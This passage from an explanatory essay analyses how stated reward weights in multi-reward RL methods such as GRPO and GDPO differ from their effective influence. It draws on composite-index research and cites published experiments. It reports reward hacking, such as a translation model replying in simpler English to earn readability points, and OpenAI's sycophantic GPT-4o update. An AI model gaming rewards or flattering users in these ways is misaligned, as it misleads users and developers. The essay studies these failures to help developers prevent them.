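The dean could fix this by rescaling all three criteria to a variance of 1. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, perhaps because the same conscientious people do both well, the variance of the total is (3 + 2 × 0.7)/9, or 0.489.

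| Criterion | Stated weight | Squared correlation with total | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 33.3% | 0.227 | 22.7% |
| Teaching | 33.3% | 0.657 | 38.6% |
| Administration | 33.3% | 0.657 | 38.6% |

By squared correlation, teaching now matters almost three times as much as publications. The squared correlations add up to 1.54 because the variation that teaching and administration share is counted in both. A reward pipeline has the same structure if it combines one accuracy check with two reward models that both score polite, detailed answers higher.

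### Six real indices

Paruolo and colleagues estimated main effects for six published indices. For every indicator in an index, they compared its stated and measured importance, both relative to the indicator with the highest weight. They summarized each index by the largest gap between the two. A gap of 0 means that stated and measured relative importance match for every indicator.

| Index | Largest gap | Stated weights and main effects |
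|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | 0.07 | Three parts with equal weights have main effects of 0.84 to 0.90 |
| Index of African Governance | 0.34 | Of five parts with equal weights, rule of law has 0.76 and the others 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 0.36 | Weights are 10% or 20%, and main effects run from 0.65 to 0.88 without following them |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | 0.42 | Employers' opinions (weight 10%) have 0.54, and the ratio of teachers to students (20%) has 0.21 |
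| Human Development Index, 2009 | 0.63 | Weights run from 11% to 33%, and main effects only from 0.78 to 0.84 |
| Sustainable Society Index | 0.91 | Of two parts with equal weights, one has about two thirds and the other less than a tenth |

The two indices with the largest gaps have them for opposite reasons. In the 2009 Human Development Index, every pair of indicators has a correlation of at least 0.70, so they all rank countries in roughly the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, some parts are negatively correlated, so a country's strength on one tends to cancel out its weakness on another. Helpfulness and caution probably tend to be negatively correlated on risky prompts and positively correlated on ordinary ones.

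The gap is a rough measure, and I would not read much into the middle of the table. It compares a ratio of weights with a ratio of variances, which depends on the squares of the weights. Two uncorrelated indicators with equal spreads and weights of 2 and 1 would therefore have a gap of 0.25 even if nothing had gone wrong. A more basic objection is that the exchange rates in a weighted sum don't depend on how the data are distributed, so a builder who meant the weights as exchange rates has no reason to correct them.

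### Importances that no weights can produce

A builder could instead start from the intended importances and solve for the weights. Paruolo and colleagues call this the inverse problem, and for linear relationships they give an exact solution:

w is proportional to C⁻¹g, with g_i = z_i × SD_i / SD_1

Here C is the matrix of all variances and covariances, SD_i is the standard deviation of component i, and z_i² is its intended importance relative to the first component. In the dean's second case, equal importance requires weights of 46% for publications and 27% for each of the others.

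The solution is unique, so if it contains a negative weight, no set of positive weights can produce the intended importances. This happened for four of the five indices to which Paruolo and colleagues applied the formula. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index. To make its two main parts equally important, its builders would have had to change their weights from 2/7 each to 0.16 for the use of resources and 0.41 for "Sustainable World".

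Sometimes no set of non-negative weights can give indicators their intended relative importance. The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a third of the weight of income. But enrolment has a correlation of at least 0.70 with every other indicator, and hence with any positively weighted sum of them. If importance is measured by squared correlation with the index, the importance of enrolment is at least 0.49, even with a weight of zero. The importance of income can't exceed 1, so a third of it is at most 0.33.

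A property can be associated with the reward even when its stated weight is zero. If longer answers tend to be more accurate, a reward for accuracy alone will favour longer answers. Length then has an effective weight of zero but a nonzero main effect. An auditor needs both numbers, because the effective weight identifies the terms that produce the differences in reward, while the main effect also picks up properties correlated with those terms. The correlation may break during training, because the policy can find long answers that are no more accurate, or short ones that are.

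### The same formula in reinforcement learning

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the corresponding result for GRPO. Suppose the developer adds up several rewards R_1, R_2 and so on, and A is the advantage computed from the total. With a very large group of responses,

Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ_i × σ)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the reward, X_i is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. The proof is short. Within a group, GRPO subtracts one constant from every total and divides by another, and neither step changes a correlation. Squaring the result gives the index builders' R_i², with the stated weights folded into the rewards.

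Real groups are small, but the formula still holds within each group if one uses that group's own variances. A reward's influence therefore changes from prompt to prompt. Ichihara and colleagues also prove the formula for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The imbalance comes from adding rewards with different spreads, so dropping the division would not remove it.

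The correlation indicates how much a training update raises R_i. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηA), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The average of R_i then rises by about η × Cov(R_i, A), or η × Corr(R_i, A) when measured in R_i's own standard deviations. This only approximates real training, because a neural network can't adjust each response separately.

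Ichihara and colleagues simulated two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The standard deviation of the total is √26, or about 5.1, so the formula gives a correlation with the total of 1/√26 = 0.20 for the first reward and 5/√26 = 0.98 for the second. An update that improves the second reward by one standard deviation improves the first by only a fifth of its own standard deviation. The first reward accounts for 4% of the total's variance and the second for 96%.

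A large spread can also be mostly noise. In another simulation, the policy chose among 50 options, and three rewards measured the same underlying quality with random errors whose standard deviations were 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. The third reward was an almost perfect guide to the best option. But in the sum of the three rewards, the noise had a standard deviation of about 9, compared with about 3 for the real differences in quality. GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all, although the values did not conflict. A developer who adds an unreliable reward to a reliable one can end up training mostly on the unreliable reward's errors.

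### The translation model that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues then trained three small language models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. They added two rewards with equal weight. BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored the translation's accuracy, and jReadability scored how easy the Japanese was to read. GPT-4o-mini compared the overall quality of the resulting translations with that of the original model's translations.

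| Model | BLEURT before and after GRPO | jReadability before and after GRPO | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Qwen | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Llama | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.90 | 35.6% |

All three models gained readability and lost accuracy. Llama went furthest, learning to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually to stop using Japanese characters. In one example, it answered an English sentence with a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

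The spreads predict the direction of the change. Across four kinds of text, the original Llama's accuracy scores had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.09, and its readability scores had 0.16 to 0.23. If the two were uncorrelated, readability would account for 85% to 92% of the variance in the total. (These are spreads across different texts, whereas GRPO uses spreads among responses to the same text. In Sarashina's training, readability had the larger spread throughout.)

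By the stated weights, the English sentence is the better answer. Its total is 0.99 + 0.57 = 1.56, while a proper Japanese translation of the same sentence, from a model trained with a different method, scored 0.40 + 0.69 = 1.09. With equal weights, a point of readability counted as much as a point of accuracy, and it was much easier to gain. So it's a little misleading to say that GRPO ignored the stated weights. The developers had chosen to trade points one for one between two scales with different units, and probably none of them would have defended that choice if they had seen the two sentences side by side.

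The reward also had no term for writing in the right language. In a similar experiment with English-to-Chinese translation, GRPO raised the share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%. Adding a large penalty for such outputs cut the share to 1.2% and raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 33.2% to 71.5%, so most of the damage came from the missing language requirement. Ichihara and colleagues' own remedy, which rescales each reward by its spread before summing the rewards, held the share to 5.6% without the penalty.

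The number of responses per prompt, or group size, also changed the balance between readability and accuracy. With a group size of 2, GRPO brought Sarashina to 0.77 for readability and 0.67 for accuracy. With 6, it reached 0.87 and 0.64. Developers normally choose the group size to suit their computing budget, and few would think of it as deciding how much accuracy to give up.

The effect was weaker in larger models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained some readability and lost no accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.57, while its readability rose from 0.89 to 0.92. Before training, it scored about the same as the smaller Llama did after training, so it may have had less left to exploit. The evidence comes from a handful of models and an automatic judge, and the researchers did not test real tasks with three or more rewards.

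### How the balance shifts between prompts and during training

The spread of the rewards also affects how much each prompt counts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a group with tiny differences in reward can produce advantages as large as those of a group with large ones. Suppose two prompts have two responses each. On the first, a safe response scores 10 and a dangerous one scores 0. On the second, the responses differ slightly in tone and score 5.1 and 4.9. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, so a difference of 0.2 in tone counts as much in the policy update as a difference of 10 in safety.

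In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied this divisor when there are several rewards. In their example of four responses and three rewards, the first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 and a variance of about 0.17 each. The third is only weakly correlated with them and has a variance of 14.17, which is 91% of the total reward's variance of 15.55. When covariances are included, the third reward has an effective weight of 93%, and the other two have 3% each.

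Every response in a group has the same divisor, so the divisor changes how far the policy moves but not which response gets the higher advantage. If the third reward varies a lot on some prompt, the other two move the policy less on that prompt, even if they agree with each other almost perfectly. Hu and colleagues propose computing the divisor from correlations instead of covariances, which leaves the trade-offs between rewards as the developer set them.

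Their coding experiments also provide a way to see how effective weights move during training. The reward for a program has seven components, including 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing all tests. Both are yes-or-no rewards. If a share p of programs earns such a reward, its variance is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and close to zero when almost every program succeeds or almost every program fails. The table applies the effective-weight formula to these two components alone, using the success rates that Hu and colleagues measured on 228 test problems. (A program can pass the tests only if it runs, so the two are correlated.)

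| Qwen coding model | Programs that run | Programs that pass | Effective weight of running | Effective weight of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, before training | 61.4% | 1.8% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, after GRPO | 87.7% | 3.1% | 39% | 61% |
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 80.7% | 14.9% | 22% | 78% |

The stated weights are the same in every row. The small model first learns mainly to write programs that run. Once most of them do, the reward for running varies little, and the model learns mainly to pass the tests. The shift is welcome here because a program has to run before it can pass. The same arithmetic would apply to a safety reward. Once nearly all responses in training are safe, the safety reward has almost no influence on further updates, and it has none in a group where every response is safe.

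### The five attributes of HelpSteer2

NVIDIA trained a reward model to predict all five of HelpSteer2's ratings, but it needed a single score to train policies. Wang and colleagues used what they call a goodness score:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The next table combines these weights with the standard deviations of the annotators' ratings.

| Attribute | Stated weight | Share of stated weights | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Effective weight |
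|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 34% | 1.27 | 0.83 | 39–43% |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 42% | 1.27 | 1.02 | 50% |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 24% | 0.65 | 0.29 | 7–11% |

The effective weights are ranges because Wang and colleagues published each attribute's correlation with helpfulness but not the correlation between correctness and coherence. Given how strongly those two attributes each correlate with helpfulness, their correlation with each other must lie between 0.18 and 0.76.

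Coherence has almost a quarter of the stated weight but about a tenth of the effective weight, because nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. The same formula would give coherence more influence on responses from a weaker model. These figures describe the annotators' ratings, but the balance in training depends on the reward model's predictions for the policy's own responses, which NVIDIA did not publish.

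Wang and colleagues report that this combination of weights best separated the chosen from the rejected responses on RewardBench, the reward model test mentioned earlier. They didn't choose the weights by deciding what a point of correctness should be worth, so the exchange rates reflect the benchmark's mix of tasks and the preferences of whoever labelled it.

For their own RewardBench results, they used all five attributes and searched for the best weights separately for each reward model.

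| Attribute | Weight, 70-billion-parameter model | Weight, 340-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

(The paper prints the helpfulness weight of the larger model as "0, 3", evidently a slip for 0.3.)

Four of the weights hardly differ, but the weight of helpfulness falls by more than half. In the smaller model, a point of helpfulness makes up for 0.81 points of correctness, and in the larger one for 0.41. The 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness in the data is a more plausible explanation than a change in anyone's values, which is unlikely because both models learned from the same annotations. When two attributes nearly always rise and fall together, a search can settle on almost any split of weight between them, because the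 split barely affects the ranking on the benchmark. The same was true of the weights in the 2009 Human Development Index. The split does matter if training produces responses that people find helpful but that are wrong.

A large effective weight for correctness also didn't guarantee accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the goodness score with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method, and the policy's result on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format that test uses. Another policy they trained, using DPO on pairs selected by the same goodness score, improved to 0.633.

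### Adding a signal to a reward that already works

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is the best-known case of a developer blaming a model's behavior on a shift in the balance between rewards. OpenAI has not published the weights or spreads of its primary signal and the user-feedback signal it added, but a simple calculation shows how easily a new signal can weaken the effect of an old one.

Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and both signals have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the squared correlation between the primary signal and the total, first when the signals are uncorrelated and then when their correlation is −0.5, as it might be on prompts where users like flattery and the primary signal penalizes it.

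| Stated weight of the new signal | Signals unrelated | Correlation of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The primary signal has a stated weight of 1 in every row, but in the bottom right cell, training no longer improves that signal at all. How much influence the primary signal loses depends on the correlation, which can differ between topics, so it could keep most of its influence on factual questions and lose it in emotional conversations.

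OpenAI's account also explains why its checks missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and it had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have held up the release. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the company lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such trials. If a reward signal has too much influence, a test based on the same kind of signal will tend to show an improvement. Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

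The explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI presented it as an early assessment a week after the release and did not report retraining the model without the new signal. It also said that users' saved memories can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Any of the other changes in the update might have contributed.

The evidence is better for ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, where the favoured property had no stated weight. The reward for the "Nerdy" personality, meant to encourage a playful style, tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

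During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs that mentioned the creatures ended up in the data for later supervised training, which made the model still more likely to mention them. Comparing average scores with and without a given word exposed the reward. This comparison is a simple version of the main effect, and it works for properties that appear nowhere in the reward formula.

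## Rescaling rewards so that the stated weights take effect

A developer who wants equal stated weights to have equal effects can rescale the rewards before adding them, as Ichihara and colleagues did for their translation models. Researchers have since published several other corrections that give the stated weights different meanings, so choosing one is a decision about values as well as statistics.

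### Normalizing each reward before adding

At NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reversed the order of two steps in GRPO. GRPO adds up the rewards and then normalizes the total within the group. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) works as follows:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean for that reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. A reward that is the same for every response in the group contributes zero.
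2. Multiply each normalized reward by its stated weight and add them up.
3. Normalize these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't produce larger updates.

Suppose the policy writes two responses, and two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards score them, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. The table shows the advantages of the worse and better responses, with GDPO's figures taken before the third step.

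| Rewards earned by the two responses | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

GRPO treats all three cases alike. In the second case the gap between the totals is twice as large, but so is the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. GDPO normalizes each reward separately to −0.71 and +0.71 and then adds the results, so its advantages in the second case are twice as large. Both algorithms prefer the same response in every row, so they differ here only in how strongly each prompt moves the policy.

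(Liu and colleagues add that GDPO would give nonzero advantages to three responses that each earn exactly one of the two rewards. With equal weights it doesn't. Every response that earns one reward misses the other, so the two normalized values cancel.)

With more responses, GDPO can also change which one ranks higher. These are the four responses from the earlier example, with stated weights of 0.5 and 0.5:

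| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Total of raw marks | Total of normalized marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | −1 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | +1 |

Accuracy and brevity now each account for half of the variance, instead of 3% and 97%. Because accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 and brevity has one of 3, a point of accuracy now makes up for six points of brevity instead of one. Equal stated weights can mean that points trade one for one or that the two rewards have equal influence, but they can mean both only when the standard deviations are equal. Using GDPO means judging one standard deviation of accuracy to be worth one standard deviation of brevity, however large those are in the group.

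Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to request the right function with the right arguments. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the format was correct in 80.7% of cases with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved on GRPO by 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct format.

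Two later papers adopted GDPO for related reasons. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning music into programs, argues that without it, a high-variance reward can dominate regardless of the weights the developer intended. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that under GRPO, if two rewards tend to move in opposite directions, their sum may hardly vary, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation turns noise into large advantages.

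The largest benefit appears in image captioning. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three equally weighted rewards: how many of a caption's statements are correct, how much of a reference caption it covers, and how well it reads. On DCScore, a test of correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 52.0 after training with separate normalization, and 38.0 after training with GRPO, which does not normalize the rewards separately. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to the way GRPO sums the rewards, but they do not report the rewards' spreads, so readers can't check which reward dominated.

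### Prompts on which a reward barely varies

GDPO calculates the standard deviation afresh for every prompt. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, worked out what this does to the weights. If one treats the standard deviations as fixed, GDPO gives a reward with stated weight w a weight of

w / σ(x)

on prompt x, where σ(x) is the reward's standard deviation among the responses to that prompt. The less a reward varies on a prompt, the more each unit of it counts there, until it stops varying altogether and counts for nothing.

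For yes-or-no rewards, the effect is moderate. With 16 responses, the standard deviation is 0.52 if half of them earn the reward and 0.25 if all but one do. GDPO therefore gives each unit of the safety reward about twice as much weight when one response is unsafe as when half are, which many developers would welcome.

Continuous rewards can cause more trouble. In one of Olaleye and colleagues' experiments, every response that qualified for the length reward received between 0.61 and about 0.76. When all four responses to a prompt qualified, the format reward was constant and contributed nothing, while GDPO magnified the small differences in length reward by rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1. The researchers suspect that GDPO was partly training on noise.

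GRPO has the same weakness, as the earlier example of tone and safety showed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, model each reward as real quality plus random error. When the responses to a prompt are all about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation mostly amplifies error. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's scores, dropping the division raised its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. Dropping the division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact yes-or-no rewards.

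The division can also undo an explicit priority. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving planner with a reward that drops to zero if the car crashes or leaves the drivable area. In the nearly 80% of groups of planned routes that contained no safety violation, the reward varied mainly with comfort and other minor goals. GRPO scaled up those differences until they counted about as much as a crash. The table gives scores out of 100 in simulated driving.

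| Planner | Avoiding collisions | Progress along the route |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 94.83 | 91.64 |
| After GRPO | 93.87 | 94.11 |
| After GRPO with a fixed divisor | 97.32 | 91.94 |

The version in the last row still subtracts the group's mean but divides by the same constant for every prompt, so the penalty for a crash keeps its full size relative to the penalty for a bumpy ride. Both rounds of reinforcement learning used the same reward formula, which gave safety absolute priority, yet training with GRPO sacrificed some safety for progress.

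Removing GRPO's division isn't always safe either. When Liu and colleagues removed it in their tool-calling experiment, the trained model used the correct format in 0% of cases. They describe this as instability. Another possible reason is that the format reward had a sixth of the range of the correctness reward. The division enlarges the format reward on prompts where only that reward varies, and without it those prompts have little effect on training.

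### Lowering a weight and attaching a condition

Liu and colleagues next tested whether a developer can use the weights to set priorities. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on mathematics problems with two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried four length weights. Then they repeated the runs, giving the length reward only if the answer was also correct.

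The table gives results on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses over the limit. Before training, the model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses exceeded the limit.

| Weight of length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
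| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Cutting the ordinary length reward's weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the length limit, and even cutting it to 0.25 had only a small effect. Adding the condition had a much larger effect. At a weight of 1.0, it raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

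Liu and colleagues explain this by difficulty. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and both algorithms reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. The exchange rate suggests a complementary explanation. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 20% of the time if it stays within the limit and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Ignoring normalization, the average rewards are:

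| Length reward | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Weight 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Weight 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Weight 1.0, conditional on correctness | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With the ordinary reward, a short response earns more on average whenever the loss of accuracy is smaller than the length weight. Even a weight of 0.25 makes brevity worth 25 percentage points of accuracy, and the trained models lost at most about 5 points on AIME. So the stated weights may have been taking effect all along, with every length weight tested set too high.

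Under the condition, a short response earns a higher expected reward than a long one only if its accuracy, multiplied by 1 plus the length weight, exceeds the long one's accuracy. This still favours short answers on easy problems, where extra reasoning can't improve accuracy much.

This correction involves two value judgements. It gives no reward for brevity in a wrong answer, although a user might well prefer a short wrong answer to a long one. It also raises the reward for correctness, since a correct short answer now outscores a wrong short one by 1 plus the length weight, rather than by 1. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from that extra weight.

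Liu and colleagues also conclude that, once the condition is applied, changing the weight affects behaviour more predictably. That holds for GRPO, where the share of over-long responses on AIME rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell. But under GDPO, the share jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction in weight and then hardly changed.

Conditions can also depend on things other than correctness. In the captioning experiments, Ye and colleagues gave the reward for good writing only if the caption's length relative to the reference caption fell within a chosen range. CapArena, in the table, is a benchmark that compares captions head-to-head, and higher scores are better.

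| Allowed length, relative to the reference | DCScore | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 times | 39.4 | −31.0 | 80 |
| 0.5 to 1 times | 46.1 | −17.7 | 121 |
| 0.5 to 2 times | 52.0 | −19.0 | 203 |
| 0.5 to 3 times | 54.0 | −62.7 | 313 |

Raising the upper limit from 2 to 3, with the stated weights unchanged, improved completeness and correctness by two points but lowered the result in head-to-head comparisons by over 40 points. Without a lower limit, the model wrote very short captions, perhaps because captions with few claims contain few mistakes.

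Multiplying two rewards is a softer version of the same idea. Li and colleagues wanted responses that were both good and different from each other, so they multiplied a quality score by a diversity score between 0 and 1. An unusual response then gains little if its quality is low. Multiplying the scores gave a win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 53.2% for normalizing and adding them, and the two methods did about equally well on two other benchmarks. Multiplication also requires no choice of weights, but it still determines how much diversity offsets a loss of quality, and that amount depends on how good and how unusual the response already is.

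*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training runs, makes a blunter case for conditional rewards. It reports four attempts at GDPO-style normalization, none of which beat an existing method that used a single combined reward. It concludes that trainers should give secondary rewards only when the answer is correct, instead of normalizing them alongside correctness. The runs are weak evidence for that conclusion. One was unstable, and another, which already used conditional rewards, had learned nothing by the time it ran out of memory.

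### Whitening correlated rewards

Normalizing rewards makes their spreads equal but doesn't remove the correlations between them. Suppose accuracy and length rewards have weights of 1.0 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8. The normalized length reward's covariance with the total is then 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.1, only slightly below the 1.24 for accuracy. Training for accuracy therefore raises the length reward too, and a developer may feel that length has more influence than its weight of 0.3 implies.

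Whether this needs correcting depends on what the weights are for. Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three readings of the weights, and the table shows the multiplier each reading gives to the two rewards, assuming equal spreads.

| What the weights describe | Multipliers at a correlation of 0.2 | Multipliers at a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The value of each reward itself | 1.00 and 0.30 | 1.00 and 0.30 |
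| The value of uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one reward | 0.99 and 0.20 | 1.27 and −0.30 |
| The covariance of each normalized reward with the total | 0.98 and 0.10 | 2.11 and −1.39 |

Under the first reading, correlation is not a problem. If a point of accuracy is worth 1 and a point of length 0.3, those values hold however often the two occur together. Olaleye and colleagues adopt the middle reading, on the intuition that a weight of 0.3 on length shouldn't grow just because length is correlated with accuracy. They leave aside the last reading, which leads to the same kind of calculation as the index builders' inverse problem.

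Their method, WAS-PO, normalizes each reward across the whole batch and keeps a running estimate of the correlations between rewards. It then "whitens" the normalized rewards by multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the correlation matrix. This mixes the rewards so that the results are uncorrelated, and WAS-PO applies the stated weights to those results.

The negative numbers in the table mean that training would push the length reward down. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, whitening reverses the lighter one exactly when

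correlation > 2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. For 1.0 and 0.5 it is 0.80, and with equal weights no reversal occurs.

Olaleye and colleagues observed such a reversal while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Accuracy had a weight of 1.0, and a format reward, given only for correct answers, had a weight of 0.3. Early in training, nearly every correct answer also had the right format, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. At that correlation, the multipliers are 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format, and correct answers in the wrong format received the largest advantages. Over 500 steps, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rewards reached 0.86.

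By step 50 the actual correlation had dropped to about 0.41, below the threshold. But the running estimate adjusts slowly and was still above the threshold, so the reversal continued after the correlation that caused it had dropped. The condition on the format reward had helped create that correlation, so the two corrections can work against each other.

In tool calling, WAS-PO achieved a higher weighted training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, by 3.8% with three rewards and 3.9% with four. The gains did not carry over to accuracy on new prompts:

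| Rewards | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

The last row averages two runs per method, and the other rows average seven. Whitening may not even explain the gains in training, because WAS-PO also normalizes across the batch instead of within each prompt. The researchers separated the effects of these two changes only for two rewards. The table also shows mixed results for GDPO, which beat plain GRPO only with three rewards.

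Olaleye and colleagues advise against whitening a safety reward unless the developer prevents its weight from becoming negative. They did not test safety rewards, but the concern is reasonable. A good answer to an ordinary prompt is usually also safe, so helpfulness and safety scores could be highly correlated, and whitening could then make the smaller of the two weights negative.

### Weights that change during training

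Other corrections in 2026 adjust the weights as training proceeds. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from GDPO and shrink the weight of any reward that is close to its maximum:

adjusted weight = stated weight × (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the average reward in the batch as a share of its possible range, and the developer chooses γ. Suppose format and correctness have equal stated weights, and the policy earns 95% of the format reward and 40% of the correctness reward. With γ at 0.75, correctness counts more than six times as much as format.

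This method, called SA-MRPO, assumes that a value deserves less weight once the policy mostly achieves it. That seems right for format, but applying it to safety would be a serious decision, because the safety reward would keep only about 3% of its stated weight once the policy was safe 99% of the time. The paper notes that the method doesn't guarantee that a reward stays high after its weight shrinks.

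The researchers compared SA-MRPO with several alternatives on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using one reward for correctness and one for short answers. SAW and DVAO set weights according to how much each reward varies, GD²PO reduces conflicts between rewards, and Focal, like SA-MRPO, uses how close each reward is to its maximum.

| Method | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests | Average length in tokens |
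|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Focal | 45.3% | 574 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

Accuracy ranged from 33% to 50% across methods, with the same model and the same two rewards. Only SA-MRPO was more accurate than the model before training, although all the methods shortened the answers a great deal. Some of the differences reflect how each method trades accuracy against length. GD²PO, for example, produced the shortest answers, and a developer who cared mostly about cost might prefer it. Shorter answers don't justify GRPO's lower accuracy, because SAW and SA-MRPO were far more accurate at almost the same length.

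### The case for normalizing anyway

Dividing each reward by its spread replaces one set of exchange rates between rewards with another, so it is not a neutral step. The original rates are often no better, and a developer loses little by removing units that nobody chose. For example, the reward ranges in the tool-calling experiment came from an earlier project, and the translation rewards combined points from two unrelated scoring tools.

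Normalizing also protects against careless changes of unit. With GDPO, recording accuracy as a percentage instead of a mark out of 10 would have changed nothing in the earlier example. The assumption behind GDPO is at least easy to state and dispute, unlike the trade-off that results from adding raw scores.

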